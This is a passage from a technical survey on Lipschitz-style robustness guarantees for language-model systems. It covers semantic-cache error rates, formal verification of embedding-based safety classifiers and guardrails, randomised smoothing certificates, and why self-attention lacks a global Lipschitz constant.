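| Chat | 2% | 30.5% | 13% | 0.9% | 32.4% |
| Classification | 0.5% | 9.8% | 54% | 2.7% | 17.5% |
| Classification | 1% | 17.4% | 50% | 2.9% | 25.5% |
| Classification | 2% | 33.7% | 55% | 3.3% | 33.9% |
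| Search | 0.5% | 1.9% | 43% | 11% | 3.8% |
| Search | 1% | 3.5% | 41% | 12% | 6.9% |
| Search | 2% | 6.6% | 39% | 12% | 11.9% |

The search rows are the most relevant to a chatbot because their queries come from a real log. With a permitted error rate of 1%, vCache reuses an answer for only 3.5% of these queries, and about one in eight of the reused answers is wrong. The error rate over all queries is still below 1% because most queries get a fresh answer. Some of the errors are probably by design, since the rule sometimes reuses an answer with a low estimated chance of being correct.

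Two features of vCache explain why it doesn't use its full error allowance. It needs at least four records for a stored prompt before it reuses the answer, and between 33% and 64% of its decisions involved a prompt with fewer. It also gives every query its own allowance of δ, which goes unused when the query has no close match. In the search stream, 30% of queries have no equivalent among the other queries.

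Surplus shares records among stored prompts that it has identified as paraphrases and pools the permitted error over the whole stream. It ranks queries by estimated risk and reuses answers for the safest ones until their total estimated risk reaches the limit. This gave 40% more hits than vCache. A hypothetical cache that knew all the correct labels in advance and chose the best threshold for each stored prompt had at least four times vCache's hit rate at a permitted error of 1%. That advantage is partly due to hindsight, because a threshold chosen after the fact can perfectly fit a prompt with only one or two later matches. Still, the result suggests that a separate radius for each prompt could cover many more paraphrases than any single radius.

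Surplus answered these four search queries from its cache at a range of embedding distances, and a human reviewer judged all four correct. "City of baltimore real estate taxes" was 0.19 from its stored match, and "does cbd show on drug tests" was 0.22. "Credit card for very bad credit" was 0.38 from "credit cards for horrible credit", and "best workout plan for weight loss" was 0.47 from "best workout routine to lose weight". A similarity threshold of 0.97 would have excluded the last two.

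Giving each prompt x its own radius amounts to giving it its own Lipschitz constant L(x), and the bound for a pair of prompts uses the larger of their two constants. vCache can learn these values because the same questions come up again, but a developer who wants a bound on questions nobody has asked yet has no records to learn them from.

Changing the distance has helped less, at least on search queries. *MVR-cache* (Noshad, Zheng and Wu, 2026) keeps vCache's rule but compares prompts using several vectors for each. Cui and colleagues ran this system on the search stream at a permitted error of 1% and got a hit rate of 3.2%, against 3.0% for vCache in the same code. The gain was larger on classification prompts at a permitted error of 0.5%, where the hit rate rose from 9.1% to 12.3%.

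The streams that change over time test the assumption of a fixed distribution. In one, the classification prompts arrive sorted by class. Cui and colleagues calibrated a single fixed threshold on the first 10% of this stream, using conformal risk control, which is related to the method for calibrating a radius described earlier. With a permitted error of 1%, the actual error ended between 11% and 13%. vCache, which adapts as prompts arrive, did much better, but with a permitted error of 2%, its error reached 2.9% in its worst run. Surplus kept its error within the limit in all 15 combinations of stream and permitted error.

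Surplus does this partly by sending a random 20% of its would-be hits to the model anyway and checking whether the stored answer would have been right. It serves stored answers for the other 80%, so it estimates four served errors for each error found this way. Cui and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average for any order of queries. It estimates the total number of wrong answers served but doesn't identify which users got them.

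### What counts as a correct answer

All these error rates depend on a yes-or-no judgement of whether two questions, or two answers, are equivalent, which is the kind of relation an embedding distance was meant to replace. On the chat stream, with a permitted error of 1%, vCache's hit rate was 16.4% under the benchmark's labels. With the same questions and encoder, it was about 6.7% when the language model Qwen3-8B compared the answers, and 3.0% when the larger Qwen3.8-27B did so on one ordering of the stream. On the search stream, Qwen3-8B was more lenient than the benchmark, and the hit rate rose from 3.5% to 5.4%. Cui and colleagues had two members of their own group review samples of hits, and on search queries the reviewers were stricter than the benchmark labels, so the true share of wrong hits there is probably higher than one in eight.

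vCache's guarantee also defines a correct stored answer as one that matches what the model would have answered. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of vCache on questions that require several steps of reasoning over facts that change during the experiment. Measured against the true answers, 62% to 92% of the cache hits were wrong. The models answered only 8% to 38% of the questions correctly, so the cache was mostly repeating their mistakes. The guarantee still held, because it covers only disagreement with the model. Like the Lipschitz bound, it doesn't test whether the model is right.

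Changing facts also cause problems. The question "Who runs this company?" has the same text before and after a new appointment, so the embedding distance is 0, but the correct answers differ. No value of L allows for this unless the input includes the date or the relevant facts.

A cache's error rate is evidence about whether questions within a given distance need different answers, and so about how large L must be for a useful model. It is much weaker evidence about how much a particular model's output changes between those questions. When a question goes to the model, vCache compares one new answer with one stored answer, so it can't separate the effect of the wording from sampling noise. When the cache reuses an answer, the model doesn't run, so the closest pairs, which the bound restricts most, produce the least data.

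An operator could fill this gap by extending the audits to run the query test from the previous section on the stored and new questions for a random sample of hits. This would measure the ratio D/d for pairs that come from real users. The 3/n limit would then apply to the hits, as long as the traffic stayed the same.

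## Proofs for classifiers that read the sentence embedding

Auditing real traffic can limit how often a model violates the Lipschitz bound, but only a proof covers every input. A proof is easiest for a system with two parts: a fixed sentence encoder e, and a small classifier g that reads only the embedding. The system's output for a sentence x is then g(e(x)). Developers build filters this way, for example to detect questions that a chatbot should not answer. The bound becomes

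D(g(e(x)), g(e(x'))) ≤ L · ‖e(x) − e(x')‖,

and it holds for all sentences if g satisfies it for all vectors. Nobody has to analyse the encoder, as long as the bound measures distance with the same encoder that the classifier reads.

### The constant of a logistic classifier

The simplest such g is a logistic classifier. It computes a score z = w · e(x) + b, where w is a vector of weights and b is a number, and turns the score into a probability of "yes", p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Its Lipschitz constant follows in three steps:

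1. The slope of p as a function of z is p(1 − p). This is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4, so |p − p'| ≤ |z − z'|/4.
2. The scores differ by w · (e(x) − e(x')). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ‖w‖ · ‖e(x) − e(x')‖.
3. With two outcomes, total variation is |p − p'|, so the bound holds with L = ‖w‖/4.

This agrees with Nair's constant of 1/2 for softmax, because applying softmax to the scores z/2 and −z/2 gives the same probabilities, and each score changes half as much as z.

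Suppose embeddings have three dimensions, w = (6, 2, 3) and b = −6. The length of w is 7, so L = 1.75, and the bound is vacuous for sentences more than 0.57 apart. Suppose two sentences have embeddings (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) and (2/3, 1/3, 2/3), which have length 1 and are 0.47 apart. Their scores are 0.33 and 0.67, and their probabilities are 0.58 and 0.66. The output changes by 0.08, while the bound is 0.82. The bound is loose here because it must also hold for embeddings that differ in the direction of w, where the score changes fastest, and these two differ almost at right angles to w.

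A developer can lower L by penalising large weights during training, but the classifier then becomes less decisive. For example, an encoder placed the drug instruction and its reversal 0.28 apart. To give each the right answer with 95% probability, the classifier needs scores that differ by 5.9, so ‖w‖ must be at least 21 and L at least 5.3. The general inequality L ≥ D/d requires only 3.2. The logistic classifier needs a larger L because its curve flattens towards 0 and 1.

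For a network with hidden layers, multiplying the largest factors by which each layer stretches a distance gives a valid Lipschitz constant. This constant is usually far too large, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the direction that the next layer stretches most. Researchers therefore often check regions of the embedding space directly.

### Regions and verifiers

Region-based verification checks, for one sentence x at a time, whether the classifier gives the same label to every vector in a region around the embedding e(x). If the label is constant within distance r of e(x), the Lipschitz bound for labels holds with L = 1/r for every pair that includes x. Because x is fixed, the proof needs only one copy of the network.

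Three shapes are common:

- **Balls.** The region contains every vector within ε of the embedding. In practice it is usually a cube, in which each coordinate may change by up to ε.
- **Boxes.** The developer embeds the sentence and several paraphrases, and takes the range from the smallest to the largest value in each coordinate.
- **Rotated boxes.** The developer first turns the axes towards the directions in which these embeddings vary most. If the paraphrases lie along a diagonal, an ordinary box has to be wide in every coordinate, but a rotated one can be long and thin.

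Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, would ideally use the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points, but computing it takes too long in many dimensions. Even a rotated box contains many points that no paraphrase produces. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, and each corner combines extreme values from different sentences.

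A verifier then searches the region for a counterexample, a vector with the wrong label. Marabou, the main verifier in the study, is complete, which means that given enough time it either returns a counterexample ("satisfiable", or SAT) or proves that none exists ("unsatisfiable", or UNSAT). It can do this because the hidden units compute max(0, z), which is linear on either side of zero. Once we choose a side for every unit, the network is linear and the search is a linear program. Marabou splits the problem into these cases as needed. ERAN is faster but incomplete. It computes ranges that are sure to contain each unit's values, and if the ranges are too wide, it returns "unknown" even when the region has no counterexample.

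*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a benchmark built with this method. The benchmark has 1,080 problems, each with a small network and a 30-dimensional box, and allows 20 seconds per problem.

### Verifiability and generalisability

Casadio and colleagues tested whether such proofs cover the sentences people might write. One classifier had to recognise questions such as "Are you a robot?", so a chatbot can disclose what it is. The other had to recognise medical questions, so the chatbot can avoid giving medical advice. Both were small networks with 30 inputs and 128 hidden units, on top of the all-MiniLM-L6 encoder. They were about 94% accurate on test questions.

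The study reports two measures for each set of regions. Verifiability is the share of regions in which the verifier proves that every vector gets the right label. Generalisability is the share of new sentences whose embeddings fall inside the regions. The new sentences came from automatic edits to the training sentences, such as typos, deleted words and changed tenses. For the medical questions, they also included rewrites by Polyjuice, a model based on GPT-2.

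The table gives the results for ordinarily trained classifiers with the ERAN verifier.

| Region | Robot questions: verified | Robot questions: new sentences inside | Medical questions: verified | Medical questions: new sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Boxes around edited versions of each sentence | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |
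| One box for the whole class | 0% | 50.9% | 0% | 37.1% |

The smallest cubes are easy to verify, but for medical questions they contained only 10 of 11,209 new sentences, so the proofs covered little beyond the training sentences. Larger cubes contain many more sentences, but the proofs fail for them.

Boxes around edited sentences did better than the larger cubes on both measures, though the smallest cubes passed verification more often. On the robot questions, the boxes and the larger cubes had about the same volume, so the improvement must come from the shape. Marabou, which verified more regions than ERAN, verified 11.7% of the boxes for robot questions and 61.6% for medical ones, compared with 1.8% and 38.0% of the larger cubes.

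The generalisability figures are probably too high for real users' questions. The boxes surround edited versions of the training sentences, and the new sentences are further edits of the same training sentences. A user's question may not be a variant of any training sentence.

### The embedding gap

The boxes for robot questions fill only about 6 × 10⁻²³ percent of the space that the training data spans, but they contain almost half of the edited sentences. Sentences occupy a tiny part of the embedding space, and nearly every vector that a verifier considers does not correspond to any sentence. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap, and also use the term for the opposite problem, where the encoder places sentences with different meanings close together.

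The gap can make a proof fail because of a point that no sentence can reach. The two embeddings in the earlier example have probabilities of 0.58 and 0.66, so both get the label "yes". The box around them also contains the corner (2/3, 1/3, 1/3), where the probability is 0.42, so a verifier rejects the box. But that corner has length 0.82, and every embedding has length 1, so no sentence can have it as its embedding.

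### Training classifiers on the regions

Casadio and colleagues also trained classifiers to be easier to verify. One method added the edited sentences to the training data. The other, adversarial training, searches a region for the vector that the classifier handles worst and trains on that vector. The search repeatedly moves the vector in a direction that increases the classifier's error, and brings it back whenever it leaves the region. The regions are usually cubes, but Casadio and colleagues adapted the method to search the boxes around edited sentences. They call this version semantically robust training.

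The table shows the share of boxes that Marabou verified.

| Training | Robot questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.7% | 61.6% |
| Edited sentences added to the data | 11.3% | 38.2% |
| Worst vectors in cubes (ε = 0.05) | 41.9% | 66.2% |
| Worst vectors in boxes | 45.1% | 82.2% |

Training on boxes lowered accuracy on test questions by only about one percentage point. Another complete verifier, αβ-CROWN, raised the result for medical questions from 82.2% to 88.4%.

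Casadio and colleagues credit the improvement to the information about meaning in the boxes. The evidence for this is mixed. On robot questions, most of the gain came from training on the worst vectors in either shape, and boxes added only three points over cubes. On medical questions, boxes added 16 points in the comparison above, but only two to four points when Marabou checked boxes built from typos. With ERAN as the verifier, the classifier trained on cubes did slightly better than the one trained on boxes.

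The share of new sentences that a proof covers is also lower than either measure, because generalisability includes sentences in boxes that failed verification. If verified boxes contain as many new sentences as the others, the proofs cover roughly 22% of the edited robot questions and 24% of the medical ones.

Training on regions can also make a classifier too insensitive, as Tramèr and colleagues found in image classifiers. In a second set of experiments, Casadio and colleagues built the boxes from a wider mix of edits, including rewrites by Vicuna, an open chatbot. For robot questions, recall (the share of these questions the classifier caught) rose from 91.3% to 98.6%, while precision (the share of flagged questions that were about robots) fell from 95.7% to 85.0%. With a much larger encoder based on GPT, precision fell from 96.7% to 60.2%. For medical questions, precision with the small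 encoder fell by only two points. Casadio and colleagues accept false alarms because they see these classifiers as safety filters, where missing a question is worse.

### Certificates for guardrail classifiers

A guardrail classifier screens a chatbot's prompts or replies for harmful content. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each applies a logistic classifier to the transformer's last hidden state, in place of a sentence embedding. The researchers collected the hidden states of 10,000 toxic texts and drew rotated boxes around them, either one box for all the texts or one for each cluster. They checked whether every vector in a box scores above the classifier's threshold for "toxic".

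This question doesn't need a search. The probability rises with z, so only the lowest z in the box matters. Since z is a sum with a separate term for each coordinate, we can minimise each term on its own. If coordinate i ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ, then

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

The score z is lowest when each dimension with a positive weight is at the lower end of its range and each dimension with a negative weight is at the upper end. In the three-dimensional example all weights are positive, so z_min = 4 + 0.67 + 1 − 6 = −0.33, at the corner with probability 0.42. If the probability at z_min is above the threshold, the whole box passes; otherwise, the corner is a counterexample. The check is exact, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, so the method works even for large models.

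None of the classifiers passed, with one box or several, at either of two thresholds. To find out why, Kezins and colleagues ran the classifiers on the toxic texts they had used to draw the boxes, and some scored as low as 0.002 to 0.070. The failures therefore reflect real misclassified texts, not just empty corners of the boxes. A box contains every text it was drawn around, so a single misclassified text is enough to make it fail. Running the classifiers on the 10,000 texts would have revealed the same problem without a proof. The study gives one verdict for each set of clustered boxes, so it doesn't show whether some of the smaller boxes passed.

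The boxes also described toxic text poorly. For GPT-2, a box around 9,900 toxic texts contained 83% of new toxic texts but also many harmless ones. For Llama, it contained only 23% of new toxic texts. Kezins and colleagues conclude that Llama spreads its representations of harm widely, but the number of dimensions explains much of the difference between the models. A new text has a 2/9,901 chance of falling outside the range of 9,900 similar texts in any one coordinate. If the coordinates were independent, 86% of new texts would fall inside a box with GPT-2's 768 coordinates, but only 44% would fall inside one with Llama's 4,096, even if Llama's toxic texts were no more spread out.

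Kezins and colleagues also tried a probabilistic version. They fitted one or more multivariate normal distributions to the hidden states of the toxic texts. The score is a linear function of the hidden state, so under a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ it is normal too, with mean w · μ + b and variance wᵀΣw. The probability that a score exceeds the threshold τ is then

1 − Φ( (ln(τ/(1 − τ)) − mean) / standard deviation ),

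where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The table compares these probabilities with the share of 100 toxic test texts that each classifier caught.

| Classifier | Certified probability, best-balanced threshold | Toxic test texts caught at that threshold | Certified probability, lowered threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.55 | 86% | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 | 0.90 | 85% | 0.98 |
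| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100% | 0.80 |

The certified probability is exact for the fitted distribution, but it applies to toxic texts only if the distribution fits them. BERT caught 86 of the 100 toxic test texts, which would be very unlikely if the true rate were 55%. The fit is therefore probably poor, and counting detected texts would give a better estimate. The researchers also lowered the threshold so that each classifier caught all 100 toxic test texts, but at that threshold BERT also flagged 59 of the 100 harmless ones.

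Neither version covers the transformer that produces the hidden states. Kezins and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with their inability to turn a counterexample vector back into text.

### Smoothing in a semantic space

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for classifiers that are too large for a verifier. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent label. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, add the noise to a vector that represents the whole text. Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and the most frequent label has a probability p above one half. The label then stays the same for every vector within the radius

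R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so that Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28.

Moving the vector by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. In the worst case, the boundary between the labels is a flat surface at right angles to this movement, and the probability of the label falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). That stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). The argument doesn't depend on the classifier's internals, so it works for a deep network such as BERT.

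Smoothing also gives a Lipschitz bound for the label from a single noisy copy. The total variation between two normal distributions whose centres are a distance d apart is 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1, which is at most 0.4d/σ. Applying a classifier cannot increase the total variation, so L = 0.4/σ for any g. With σ = 0.4, L is 1. If the most frequent label has a probability of 0.9, it cannot change within a distance of 0.51, so the reversed drug instruction, at a distance of 0.28, would get the same label.

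Zhao and colleagues estimate p from 30,000 noisy copies, using a lower limit that holds with 99.9% confidence. Even if every copy gets the same label, this limit is only 0.99977, so no certified radius can exceed about 3.5σ.

The radius applies to vectors, so a guarantee for sentences also requires proof that the vectors of the reworded sentences are within it. Zhao and colleagues prove this for one kind of rewording, the replacement of words by similar words from a fixed list. They compute a range for each coordinate of the vector that holds for every combination of replacements. From these ranges they get R̂, an upper bound on the distance that any combination can move the vector, and they certify the text if R̂ ≤ σΦ⁻¹(p). They also train the encoder to keep R̂ small. The ranges become much too wide in a deep network, so the encoder is a small convolutional network, and BERT processes the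 vector after noise is added.

This method certified the correct label for 90.6% of Yelp reviews and 76.5% of IMDB film reviews, compared with 80.6% and 69.2% for an earlier smoothing method. An ordinary BERT correctly classified only 5.7% of the IMDB reviews when an attacker chose the replacements.

No one has proved that every free paraphrase lands within the radius, because there is no list of all the ways to say something from which to compute ranges. In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) extend certificates to inserting, deleting and reordering words, but leave out attacks that paraphrase whole sentences, noting that it is hard to preserve the meaning in such rewrites. Zhao and colleagues tested their classifier on reviews with rewritten syntax as well as replaced words, and it classified 80.7% of the Yelp reviews and 74.4% of the IMDB reviews correctly. These results are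 encouraging, but they cover only a sample of the possible rewrites.

A developer could still get a statistical guarantee by calibrating a radius on known paraphrases with the split-conformal method and certifying labels within that radius.

### Sentences in the wrong region

A region can only represent a meaning if the sentences used to build it share that meaning. Casadio and colleagues asked two people to check 290 edited sentences. For Vicuna's rewrites of the robot questions, one annotator judged that 78% kept the right label and the other 70%. The two often disagreed about which ones, with an intraclass correlation of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some rewrites were too literal, such as one that turned a user's question about where her period had gone into a request for help finding it.

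Casadio and colleagues then removed the edited sentences whose cosine similarity to the original was 0.6 or lower. With the small encoder, this kept 67% of Vicuna's rewrites of the robot questions. The filter is circular, because the same encoder determines both the box and which sentences belong in it. They note that the similarity scores were much more favourable than the human ratings.

Vicuna rephrased the robot question "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If the new question's embedding falls inside a verified region, the classifier is guaranteed to classify it as a question about robots. The encoder can also place a sentence in the wrong region even if every paraphrase is correct.

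To measure this, Casadio and colleagues propose the embedding error, the share of regions that contain the embedding of at least one sentence from another class. An embedding error of 0% doesn't prove that no region contains such an embedding, because the tester checks only some of the possible sentences.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a similar check for a single text. The developer lists some harmless edits and some that change the meaning, and embeds them all. The check subtracts the squared distance to the furthest harmless edit from the squared distance to the nearest edit that changes the meaning. A positive result proves that the encoder separates the two lists, and a result of zero or less shows that it fails to. For example, if the reversal of the drug instruction is at distance 0.28 and a faithful rewrite is at 0.51, the result is 0.08 − 0.26 =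 −0.18. Like the embedding error, this check covers only the edits on the lists.

A better verifier can't fix a failure of this kind. The proof covers g, and g receives only the vector, so every sentence embedded in a verified region gets the region's label, even if that label is wrong for the sentence. If the developer verifies regions meant for dangerous questions, a harmless question embedded there leads to a needless refusal, whereas if the regions are meant for safe questions, the proof guarantees that a dangerous question embedded there will get past the classifier.

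## Proofs for the language model as a whole

A classifier that takes only the sentence embedding e(x) as input must give the same output for two sentences with the same embedding. A chatbot takes the text itself as input, so its answer can depend on a word that has no effect on the embedding. A proof of the Lipschitz bound for a chatbot therefore has to cover the model f, the encoder e and the relation between them.

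### The joint problem

To refute the bound for a given L, we look for two texts x and x' with

D(f(x), f(x')) > L · ‖e(x) − e(x')‖.

Because the bound is a 2-safety property, proving it means showing that no pair of texts violates it. Each text passes through both the model and the encoder, so the proof involves two copies of each, and the inequality relates their four outputs.

A proof has to analyse the model and the encoder together, because it must show that pairs of texts with a large change in the model's output also have a large embedding distance. Separate analyses might find only that the largest output change over all pairs is 1 and the smallest embedding distance is close to 0. A model that satisfies the bound can have both properties, because the two extremes may come from different pairs.

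### Turning the bound into a question about one network

Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, describe how to put such questions to existing verifiers. A hyperproperty is a requirement on several runs of a system taken together, so every 2-safety property is one. Their construction has three parts:

1. An input network turns a list of numbers from a box into a pair of inputs.
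2. Two copies of the network under test process the pair.
3. A satisfaction network reads both inputs and both outputs, and computes a number that is zero or more exactly when the pair meets the requirement.

The parts join into one larger network with a single output, and the hyperproperty holds if that output is never negative. An ordinary verifier can check this if it supports networks with branches that split and rejoin.

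Boetius and Leue don't train the auxiliary networks. They build them by hand from standard units, so that the networks express the requirement exactly. For a Lipschitz constant K, the satisfaction network computes

K · maxᵢ |xᵢ − x'ᵢ| − maxⱼ |yⱼ − y'ⱼ|,

where y and y' are the outputs. Suppose K = 2, the inputs are (0.5, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.4), and the outputs differ by at most 0.5 in any coordinate. The inputs differ by at most 0.3, so the result is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and the pair passes. The satisfaction network has to read the inputs as well as the outputs, because the permitted output change depends on how far apart the inputs are.

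The bound on a language model needs a different distance on the input side, and the construction has room for one. Since the satisfaction network may be any neural network that reads the inputs, it can contain two copies of the sentence encoder and compute

L · ‖e(x) − e(x')‖ − D(f(x), f(x')).

This extends the paper, which covers neither text nor sentence encoders, and turns the joint problem into one question about one network. Boetius and Leue left testing their method for future work, and the extended version faces further difficulties.

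One difficulty is that texts don't form a box. A language model first converts each word piece into a vector. An input network built from the usual units is continuous, so the vectors it generates change gradually as its inputs move across the box. But no word lies between "withhold" and "administer", so an input network that generates both must also generate vectors that belong to no text. The embedding gap therefore arises for single words too. We could make the satisfaction network accept any input that isn't extremely close to real word vectors, but the verifier would then have to find the tiny neighbourhoods of about 50,000 vectors at every position, which amounts to trying out the words.

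Approximation causes another difficulty. Complete verifiers such as Marabou rely on units that are linear on either side of zero, but an encoder also multiplies vectors by each other, applies softmax and scales its result to length 1. A verifier has to replace these operations with approximate limits. When x and x' are nearly the same, both sides of the inequality are close to 0, so even a small error in the limits can make the computed difference between them negative. Adding slack to the bound would help but weaken the guarantee.

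### How large a network current tools can handle

*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* applied self-composition to networks with up to 50 hidden units that predict, for example, whether a borrower is a good credit risk. It required two close inputs to get the same label if the network's confidence in one of them exceeded a threshold. Close inputs near the boundary between labels can therefore get different labels if the network's confidence in both is low. Many checks took less than a minute. The slowest took 171 minutes and established that ethnicity doesn't change a network's predictions of criminal reoffending when its confidence is above 0.999.

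A network can meet the requirement simply because its confidence never exceeds the threshold. The credit network met it at every tested distance once the confidence threshold was above 0.75. If the requirement holds for all pairs of inputs, any input with confidence above 0.75 must have the same label as every other input. This is impossible because the network gives different labels to some inputs, so no input can have confidence above 0.75. The paper acknowledges that networks with low confidence can pass in this way.

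The method also doesn't extend to a model that chooses among many words. To handle softmax, the researchers replaced the true confidence with one computed from the top score and its closest rival, as if the other outputs didn't exist. For n outputs, this overstates the confidence by up to

(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)²,

plus a small error from rounding the curve to straight segments. The overstatement is 0 for two outputs and 0.17 for three, but 0.99 for 50,000. A question with only "yes" and "no" as possible answers would avoid this problem.

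*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works with larger networks. The method checks that when two inputs differ by at most ε in every coordinate, a chosen output differs by at most δ. It does this by tracking the difference between matching units in two copies of the network, one for each input. Suppose a unit computes max(0, z), where z lies between −1 and 1, and the two copies' values of z differ by at most 0.1. If we track the copies separately, we know only that each output lies between 0 and 1, so the outputs could differ by 1. Tracking the difference directly gives a bound of 0.1, because applying max(0, z) to two values never increases the difference between them.

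The limits on these differences are still approximate, so a check can fail even though the requirement holds. When this happens, Fukuda and colleagues split the problem in two, according to whether the difference at some unit is positive or negative, and check each half with tighter limits. The table shows how many problems the earlier tool RaVeN resolved without splitting, and how many more the new method resolved. The time limit per problem ranged from seven minutes to two hours.

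| Network | Units | Problems | Resolved by RaVeN | Added by splitting | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 47% |
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 54% |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 32% |
| Small photographs | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 21% |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 36% |

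For the image networks, the checks were "global" only within a small box around one starting image, and both inputs had to lie in that box. On digits and photographs, no pixel could move more than 12 of 256 brightness steps from the starting image, and the two inputs could differ by at most three steps.

Sentence encoders and language models are far larger than the networks in the table. The small encoder all-MiniLM-L6 has six layers, each with 1,536 hidden units outside its attention blocks. That makes 9,216 units per word piece, about as many as the largest network in the table has in total. The smallest GPT-2 model, from 2019, has 36,864 per word piece. For a question of 20 word pieces, two copies of both networks contain about 1.8 million units, nearly 200 times as many as the largest network in the table. That count leaves out attention, which none of the tools' test networks contained.

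A developer can still obtain a certificate for a finite list of texts without a verifier. For example, a question template with ten places and four interchangeable phrases for each gives 4¹⁰, or about a million, wordings. Running the model and the encoder once on each wording is feasible for a small model, and comparing all 550 billion pairs is simple arithmetic. If the developer can read the model's probabilities directly, the result is a proof for every pair on the list, whatever the size of the model. The proof does not cover wordings outside the template.

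### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

We can try to compute a Lipschitz constant from the model's weights instead of searching for a counterexample. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the rules for combining the constants of a network's parts. The constants multiply when one part feeds another, and they add when the network adds the outputs of two parts. If every part has a constant, these rules give a valid bound for the whole network.

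In *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) proved that no constant limits how fast the output of a transformer's attention step can change as its input changes. This step replaces the vector of each word piece with a weighted average of all the vectors in the text. The weights come from softmax applied to inner products, so each word piece gives the most weight to those whose vectors align with its own.

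The proof is simple when each vector is a single number. Let x₁, …, x_N be the numbers for N word pieces. The output for piece i is

fᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ xⱼ, where Pᵢⱼ = exp(a xᵢ xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(a xᵢ xₖ),

and a is a number that comes from the weights.

1. Set xᵢ = 0. Every product xᵢxⱼ is then 0, all the weights are 1/N, and the output is the plain average of the numbers.
2. Move xᵢ slightly. The weights shift towards the numbers with the same sign as xᵢ. At xᵢ = 0, the output changes at the rate a · Var + 1/N, where Var is the variance of x₁, …, x_N.
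3. Spread the other numbers further apart. The variance grows without limit, and so does the rate.

Suppose a = 1 and three word pieces have the numbers 0, 100 and −100. If we change the 0 to 0.01, the weight on 100 rises to 67% and the weight on −100 drops to 9%, so the output moves from 0 to 57.5, which is 5,750 times the change in the input. With 1,000 and −1,000, a change of 0.001 moves the output by 575, a ratio of 575,000. The ratio grows without limit as the numbers get further apart, so no Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs.

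The theorem concerns inputs of unlimited size, but a deployed language model has a fixed vocabulary, so its word vectors can't be arbitrarily long. Most models also rescale vectors between layers. Attention has a Lipschitz constant on a limited range, as Kim and colleagues point out, but the constant depends on the range. In the example, if all the numbers lie between −R and R, the variance is at most R², so the rate at xᵢ = 0 is at most aR² + 1/N. Doubling the range roughly quadruples this limit.

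Longer texts can also raise the constant, because one word piece can influence the outputs for all the others. Suppose N − 1 pieces share the same number and one piece has a larger number that receives exactly half of every piece's attention. Differentiating the formula for fᵢ shows that changing the larger number changes every other output at the rate ½ + ¼ ln(N − 1). For N = 101 this rate is 1.65, and the Euclidean length of the change over those 100 outputs is 16.5 times the change in the input. For N = 10,001, the factor is 280. The effect of length depends on the range of the inputs, which must be wide enough for one piece to receive as much attention as the other 10,000 combined.

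Kim and colleagues also designed a version of attention that has a finite Lipschitz constant however large the input vectors are. It scores two word pieces by the negative squared distance between their vectors instead of the inner product. Their upper bound on the constant, measured with Euclidean distance, grows slightly faster than the square root of the text's length. For a text of 1,000 word pieces and attention vectors with 64 dimensions, the part of the bound that doesn't depend on the weights is about 74. If every layer had a bound of 74 and nothing else stretched the vectors, the bound for 12 layers would be 74¹², or about 10²².

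Small errors in the constants of individual parts also multiply. If we use the old constant of 1 for softmax instead of Nair's 1/2 in each of 12 layers, the final bound is about 4,000 times too large.

### Transformers with an enforced constant

A developer can also change the architecture so that a Lipschitz constant exists, and keep it small during training. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) did this for transformers with up to 145 million parameters in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, making three main changes.

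- They replaced the usual shortcut around each block. A standard transformer computes x + block(x), so even a block with constant 1 can double the distance between two inputs. A model with 12 layers has 24 such blocks, which allows a factor of 2²⁴, or about 17 million. The new version takes a weighted average of x and block(x), which has a constant of 1 if the block does.
- They divided the inner products in attention by the vectors' dimension instead of its square root. Attention then has a constant of 1 as long as its input vectors stay within a standard length.
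- After each training step, they limited how much any weight matrix could stretch a vector. The size of this limit largely determines the constant of the whole model.

The table gives results on internet text. Accuracy is the share of word pieces the model predicted correctly, and a lower perplexity is better.

| Limit on each matrix | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard transformer) | None | 39.4% | 27 |
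| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 156 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 35 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 27 |

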